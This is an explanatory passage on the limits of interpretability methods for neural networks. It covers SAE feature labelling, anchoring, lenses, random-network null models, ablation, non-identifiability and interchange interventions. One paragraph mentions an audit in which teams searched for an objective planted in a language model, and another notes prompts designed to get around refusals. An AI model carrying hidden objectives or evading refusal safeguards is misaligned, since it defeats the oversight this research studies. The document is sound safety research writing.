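Each of the three researchers spent about two hours and gave a final category by hand to between 85 and 106 features. A classifier then extended their judgements to the rest. In all three sets of results, 45 to 51% of features were well explained, and noisy activation was by far the most common failure, at 43 to 46%. Kim and colleagues infer that most failures came from the SAE, and that retraining it would therefore help more than improving the explainers' instructions.

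That conclusion depends heavily on the classifier. Each researcher had placed between 16 and 25 features in the noisy category by hand, and the classifier raised this to more than 7,000. It used eleven measurements per feature, including the label scores and the agreement between explainers. The machine-written labels therefore influenced the classifier's judgements, which stood in for human ones. The three researchers' results also agree partly because their classifiers used the same measurements.

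Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, using a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The researchers' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's extensions of them scored 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier's scores probably understate its quality on ordinary features, because DECODE is designed to send people the ambiguous ones.

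Human judgement found problems that the automatic scores missed. A procedure that used only the scores identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and passed 58% of these noisy features as well explained. With the researchers' input, DECODE identified 67 to 87%. But the reference set isn't independent of language models either, because Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors each labelled the features, and the author consulted the model's reasons before choosing the final labels.

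One of the three researchers, P2, showed why the order matters. P2 read the explainers' shared phrases before looking at a feature's examples. For one feature the phrase was "missing", so P2 searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation. P2 later looked more closely, noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and decided that the explanation had been right. The same happened with two other features. The other two researchers usually formed their own idea from the examples first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such reversals from them.

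Kim and colleagues call this anchoring: the first answer people see influences what they look for. It made P2 too strict, because the word "missing" suggested too narrow a search. Anchoring could also make someone accept a wrong label, but that person might never notice the mistake, so we can't tell from three corrected cases how common it is. Seeing a machine's suggestion isn't always harmful. Another researcher, P1, could find no pattern in one feature's examples, then took the explainers' suggestion, "careful examination of records", checked it against the examples and rejected it.

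### Keeping the activation and changing the tool

A *lens* turns an activation from the middle of a language model into scores for words, as if the model were about to produce its output. Some lenses learn this conversion from a collection of text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the collection matters by fitting lenses to English and Chinese text and applying them to the same activations.

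When a Chinese prompt asked for the capital of the United Kingdom, a lens fitted to English text gave "London" and a lens fitted to Chinese text gave the Chinese word for London. Over 80 prompts, the English and Chinese lenses for the model Ministral-3-8B gave different top words 64 to 100% of the time, depending on the layer. He et al. also fitted two lenses to different texts in the same language, and those disagreed only 1 to 10% of the time. Most of the disagreement between the English and Chinese lenses was therefore caused by the language of the texts rather than by which texts were chosen.

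Other researchers had obtained English words from a model's activations for a Chinese prompt and inferred that the model was working in English at that point. He et al. show that the language of the words can come from the lens used to read the activations. For 39 of 80 prompts given to another model, Qwen3.5-9B, the readings were mostly in Latin script with the English lens and mostly in Chinese with the Chinese lens.

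To find what the readings had in common, they trained an SAE on each model's output weights, which convert its final activation into word scores. Each word's score then becomes a sum of contributions from features that different words can share. Where the English and Chinese lenses gave different top words, the same feature contributed most to both words' scores in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. These shared contributions are more likely to reflect something in the activation itself, though they still depend on how the SAE divides up the output weights.

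He and colleagues also tested their features without labels, identifying each one only by number. "Bug" can mean an insect or a software fault, but a language model has only one set of output weights for the word. For each meaning of a word, they chose the eight features whose contributions best distinguished it in training sentences, then used those features to predict the meaning in new sentences. The predictions were 80 to 92% accurate on three models, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the meanings in the training sentences.

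No explainer took part, so none could have influenced that result. People had specified the meanings beforehand, though, so it tested only known concepts. It shows that the features carry information about which meaning applies, but a label such as "software defects" could still miss other inputs that activate a feature.

### Calibrating the tools

Defenders of these methods can reply that scientists often use instruments before they fully understand them. For example, people could check early thermometers in melting ice and boiling water without a satisfactory theory of heat. On this view, researchers don't need to understand the weights of an SAE or an explainer before using it to interpret another network, as long as it is reliable on cases with known answers.

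An unexplained tool can provide evidence, but calibrating it requires known cases that resemble the unknown ones. A thermometer that is correct at 0 and 100 degrees is probably close at 50, because the liquid inside expands fairly smoothly. No comparable scale connects random directions in a 100-dimensional space with whatever Gemma represents.

The TopK design recovered 99.9% of planted features when they were equally common and 43% when they were not. On Gemma, versions with frozen parts scored almost as well as the fully trained version on the usual measures. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because measures that can't distinguish trained SAEs from frozen ones can't show that TopK failed on Gemma, or how many of the network's features it found.

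A useful calibration would therefore vary the planted features in the ways real ones probably vary, such as how common they are, how often they occur together and what shape they have. It would then report where the SAE stops finding them. Korznikov and colleagues have begun to do this for frequency. Their results suggest that analysts should not treat the absence of a rare feature from an SAE as evidence that the network lacks it. Planting known features inside a whole trained model would make the tests more like real use.

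Explainers need their own calibration. Researchers could write a rule, such as "active on the names of pets but not on other animals", generate activations that follow it, and count how often an explainer recovers the rule. Testing several explainers on the same rules would show how often they all get the same rule wrong, so researchers would not have to guess whether that rate is closer to 0.8% or 20%. The rules would have to cover every language and script in which people plan to use the labels. Researchers would also know the right answers before any language model suggested one, which is not the case with DECODE's reference set.

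The results would apply to kinds of feature, not to any single label. To decide how far to trust the label "pets", we need to know how often, but not why, the explainer makes mistakes like writing "animals" for a feature that responds only to pets.

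## Tests that an interpretation can fail

The label "pets" is more credible if it comes from an explainer with a good record, but it could still be one of the explainer's mistakes. To test the label, we need a check that would probably come out differently if the label were wrong. No single check can detect every kind of error. For example, if random networks lack the cluster, that is evidence that training produced it, but the result would be the same whether the cluster represented pets or small animals.

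### Predictions and blind judgements

The easiest test is to write down a prediction before looking at new inputs. Someone who has recorded that the horse will join the first cluster can't claim afterwards to have meant "indoor pets". Psychologists adopted a formal version of this after many of their published findings failed to replicate. In preregistration, researchers commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same for research on neural networks.

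A recorded prediction guards against fitting the label to the results, but it can't rule out a rival label that makes the same prediction. A gerbil and a canary should join the first cluster whether it represents pets, small animals or harmless animals, so a hundred successes with animals like these would not show which label is right. The new inputs also have to come from a different source, as the BERT neuron for "song meanings" showed.

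Even after recording a prediction, a researcher can still choose what counts as success. An annotator who hopes to see the horse in the first cluster may decide that horses are pets once it appears there. It is safer to have other people classify the new animals without knowing the hypothesis or seeing the clusters. The people who write the labels should not know what the researcher expects either, because a suggestion can anchor their judgement, as it did in the DECODE study. Blinding removes the influence of one researcher's expectations but not of assumptions that everyone shares, so blinded people, like explainers, may agree only because they share those assumptions.

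### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis methods of the time found points in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The error came from testing many points without correcting for the number of tests, much like trying 60 cluster analyses and reporting only the best match.

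*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with an untrained BERT whose weights are random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations were so strong that chance alone would produce them less than 5% of the time. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

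The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which they expect would remove the correlations. They call this the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. Correcting for multiple tests can't remove such an effect because it is real. Words stay recognisable after random layers, as they did in the random Pythia networks, so a probe can learn to pick out reviews that contain "awful". It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network had worked out the sentiment.

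To catch this mistake, researchers can apply the whole method to *B* randomised networks and count how many score at least as well as the trained one. The estimated probability of such a score from a random network is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't require hundreds of networks.

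The researchers compared trained networks with 100 random networks on each of three probing tasks. On film reviews, probes of the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer significantly better than probes of its random versions, though the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random networks. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, whose random versions kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the trained network was clearly ahead.

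A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. The researchers point out that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers. The comparison measures what training adds to that information. A nonsignificant result is also only weak evidence that training added nothing, especially when averaging over a sentence may have hidden what BERT does with individual words.

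### Four ways to go wrong

The paper distinguishes four failures that researchers often group together as fragility. The animal example can illustrate each of them:

| Failure | What goes wrong | With the animals |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, sample or settings, or ignores how many tests were run | K-means returns other groups from another starting point |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The analyst asks for two clusters, but the animals form a continuous line |
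| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Pets", "small animals" and "harmless animals" all fit |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | A probe decodes "pet", and the analyst reports that the network uses it |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistical practice deals with the estimation error, and null models deal with much of the mismatch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems. More data of the same kind can't solve it, just as more gerbils and canaries can't separate our three labels.

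### What an intervention supports

A null model can show that training produced a structure, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the network's activations while it is running. They can add a direction to an activation, which is called *steering*, or remove part of it, often by setting that part to zero, which is called *ablation*.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses some requests. A probe may be able to predict refusals from one layer only because something earlier in the network affects both the layer and the refusal. If changing the layer's activation makes the model refuse more often, that explanation fails, and the researcher can say that the change increases refusals on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the researcher has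 found the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the change will work on prompts designed to get around refusals.

A successful ablation is even weaker evidence of what a state represents. Removing a radio's fuse stops the music even though the fuse doesn't represent music. Steering is more informative when it produces a specific change predicted from the label. Still, Joshi and colleagues warn that a steering direction may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. They would want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of text, affects only the intended behaviour, and combines predictably with other interventions.

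An intervention also needs a control, such as the random deletions that Elazar and colleagues made in BERT. SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points were sometimes as good as fully trained ones at editing facts, so a successful edit alone doesn't show that an SAE found the network's own features.

### A processor that engineers understand

When people know how a system works, they can check whether an interpretation of it is right. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors as it started up one of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

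Neuroscientists study damaged brains to find out what each part does. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent with transistors, jamming one at a time in its "on" state and checking whether the game still displayed its first image. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 186 transistors were each necessary for only one game. The experiment correctly showed that Donkey Kong fails without some of these 186, but calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, because they belong to general-purpose components, such as circuits that add numbers.

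They also tried an unsupervised method, non-negative matrix factorisation, which described the activity of all the transistors as a sum of a few patterns. For Space Invaders, they used six patterns and compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Without using labels, the method had found two patterns that matched the chip's clock signals and another that matched its switching between reading and writing memory.

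This success is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they displayed the clearest of 150 possible matches. More importantly, the matches were correct but did little to explain how the chip carries out an instruction. A student of electrical engineering would explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to the right circuit, and none of the six patterns came close to showing this.

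Jonas and Kording are cautious about generalising from processors to brains, and the same caution applies to neural networks. People designed the chip, so a method might suit a trained network better. Their simulation covered only the start of each game, and their unsupervised method was linear. They suggest that experiments would reveal more if researchers could make the chip perform one kind of computation at a time.

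A language model with something planted in it is a closer match. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had separate teams search for an objective trained into a language model. Teams in such a test can't redefine success after seeing their results. If teams with SAE features found planted objectives more reliably than teams without the features, that would be evidence that the features help.

But a planted objective is a concept that someone could describe in advance, and deliberately training the network to have it may make it unusually prominent. Finding it would not show that the same tools can find a distinction the network learned on its own, especially one that people have no word for. It also would not show which of the SAE's thousands of other features have correct labels.

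### When ablation finds nothing

If a researcher ablates the pet cluster and the network's behaviour doesn't change, the network may not use the cluster, or another part of the network may have taken over its role. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation in language models and call it the hydra effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we set one unit to 0, the other still produces the right output. An analyst who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although setting both to 0 makes the output 0 whatever *X* is.

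Looking for the smallest part of the network that reproduces the behaviour doesn't help either, because *A* and *B* are each enough alone. The two are interchangeable, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation.

Different interventions can distinguish these explanations. If we set *A* to 1 when *X* is 0, the output becomes 1, but it would be 0 if only *B* mattered. Setting *B* to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that only *A* matters, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units. Adding interventions can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it. But we knew where to intervene because we had seen the wiring, and in a large network, finding the right interventions is the hard part.

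### Many explanations that fit perfectly

A question is *identifiable* if the available data allow only one answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explanations of a network are identifiable under the usual standards, using networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

Researchers studied a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed XOR, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. They found an average of about 536 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

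They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where intervening on the activations had exactly the effect that one of them predicted. They found 159 such places, including perfect matches for both algorithms, so a perfect score on these interventions did not show which algorithm the network was using.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number, but using more than four operations brought no clear further reduction. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one.

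These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. The networks are also tiny. Larger ones trained on richer data may allow fewer explanations, but the evidence so far gives no reason to assume this. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

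Some scientists would accept several good explanations of the same thing. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make identical predictions. Likewise, analysts who only want to predict or control a network's behaviour can use any explanation that lets them do so, but they need evidence against the alternatives if they claim that the network contains *the* pet feature.

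### Finding an algorithm in a random network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a sufficiently flexible method can pass intervention tests on a network that has learned nothing, even though these tests are supposed to be harder to pass than probing tests.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. For example, "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If we replace that record with one from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the algorithm outputs "Kristi" instead. To test the network, researchers swap in part of its activation from that other sentence and check whether its answer changes in the same way. The share of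 swaps that give the predicted answer is called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Researchers first need to know which part of the activation to swap. They train a map that converts the activation into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and convert the result back. Earlier work generally used linear maps that only rotate or reflect the activation space. Sutter and colleagues also tried flexible non-linear maps.

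For any algorithm and any network, some map provably matches the two perfectly under certain assumptions. These include that every input produces a distinct activation at every layer, that each layer can be set to produce any desired output, and that the network can do the task. A flexible enough map can compute the input from its activation and then output whichever activation makes the network give the required answer, so the map itself performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

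The experiments also found the match in networks that couldn't do the task, which the proof didn't cover. With non-linear maps, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on the sentences about giving. The smallest models scored higher before training than after it. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained.

Requiring a linear map therefore gives researchers a test that a network can fail, but the test assumes that the network stores information linearly. If that assumption is false, the test can miss an algorithm that the network uses. Without the assumption, however, researchers can find the algorithm in almost any network. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and it resembles the earlier problem of large probes that memorise their labels.

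The proof shows only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe this map as extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The experiments did use held-out examples, so overfitting doesn't fully explain their results. On another task, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every map. The researchers attribute this to the map being too small, so in practice the result depends on the map's size. Running the same map on random networks would show whether a high score is evidence for the interpretation.

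### Matching the claim to the evidence

Given such results, Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should say exactly what an experiment measures and which explanations it can't separate. They don't conclude that interventions are useless. They use the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, to show that what we can identify depends on what we can do to the system. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't show which one is magnetised, but bringing a magnet near them will.

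Whether an ambiguity matters also depends on how much detail we need. A researcher who wants to edit one piece of knowledge without changing others has to separate the individual directions. Steering a model may only require knowing the set of directions that together control a behaviour, so it can still work when those directions can't be told apart.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. For instance, a paper might report that a component "encodes" a concept after showing only that changing the component affects the output. That proportion depends on how they interpreted verbs like "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, and they don't present it as a count of false findings.

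This matters even to someone with a working steering method, because explanations that agree on the tested prompts can disagree on others. Success on the tested prompts therefore doesn't show when the method will stop working. An identifiability proof states the conditions under which an answer is unique. One such proof, like the one for atomic features, requires concepts to vary separately in the data. Researchers still have to check that the conditions hold, so they need to test on new kinds of text whether or not they have a proof.

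*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the same concern into steps for reporting a result:

- State which behaviour and inputs the explanation covers, which kinds of explanation were allowed, and how to measure success.
- Report how badly the best explanation still fits.
- Determine whether other explanations fit equally well, and if so, report all of them.
- Show how the result varies with seeds, datasets and choices of analysis.
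- Compare it with suitable null models.
- Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and which alternatives remain.

These steps don't apply to exploratory work, where the aim is only to suggest hypotheses. They also don't prevent researchers from choosing a question that favours their preferred explanation, though readers can at least see that choice. For our eight animals, an honest report would give the interpretation as "pets, small animals or harmless animals".

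### Testing the label "pets"

An annotator who wants to shorten that list can start with new animals on which the labels disagree. Suppose the annotator picks sixteen, four of each kind below, and records these predictions before running the network:

| Kind of animal | If "pets" | If "small animals" | If "harmless animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pets, such as a horse | First cluster | Second cluster | First cluster |
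| Small, harmless wild animals, such as a wild mouse | Second cluster | First cluster | First cluster |
| Large, harmless wild animals, such as a deer | Second cluster | Second cluster | First cluster |
| Small, dangerous wild animals, such as a scorpion | Second cluster | First cluster | Second cluster |

The annotator also sets the rule that each animal joins the cluster whose centre is nearer. People who haven't seen the clusters or heard the hypothesis then sort the animals into the four kinds. If they can't agree that a horse is a pet, the annotator replaces it with another animal before the test begins.

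Suppose all sixteen animals land where the label "pets" predicts. "Small animals" correctly predicts only four of them and "harmless animals" eight, so both of those labels fail. Random assignment would match all sixteen "pets" predictions once in 65,536 attempts on average.

Next, the annotator repeats the analysis on 20 networks with trained word embeddings but random layers. If none of them gets all sixteen right, p is about 0.048, which is modest evidence that the trained layers contribute something. The annotator then clusters static word vectors. If these clusters also get all sixteen right, the label still describes the network's cluster, but the annotator can't use the network's clusters as evidence that it represents more about pets than which words occur near their names.

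Next, while the network processes a sentence about a horse, the annotator intervenes by moving the horse's activation from (1.6, 4.0) to (8.6, 4.0). If the network uses the cluster to represent pets, it should become less likely to continue with a trip to the vet, while its predictions about the horse's size should stay the same. For comparison, the annotator moves the activation just as far along the second number, to (1.6, 11.0). If that lowers the probability of a vet trip just as much, the effect may come from disrupting the network in general. If neither move has an effect, another part of the network may be supplying the same information, and the annotator has to look for it before concluding that the cluster is unused.

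Finally, the annotator tests the procedure on networks already known to respond to a particular property. Suppose 20 of them learned to respond to whether an animal is a pet and 20 to whether it is small. If the procedure accepts the label "pets" for 18 of the first group and 3 of the second, it is six times as likely to accept the label when a network responds to pets as when it responds to size. If the procedure also accepts "pets" for the network under study, an annotator who first thought the two labels equally likely should now put the probability of "pets" at about 86%, provided that the test networks resemble that network.

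That figure compares "pets" only with "small animals". The label "animals that people give names to" would probably have passed every test so far, so it belongs in the report next to "pets", at least until someone tests an example that could separate the two, such as a dairy cow that has a name but isn't a pet.
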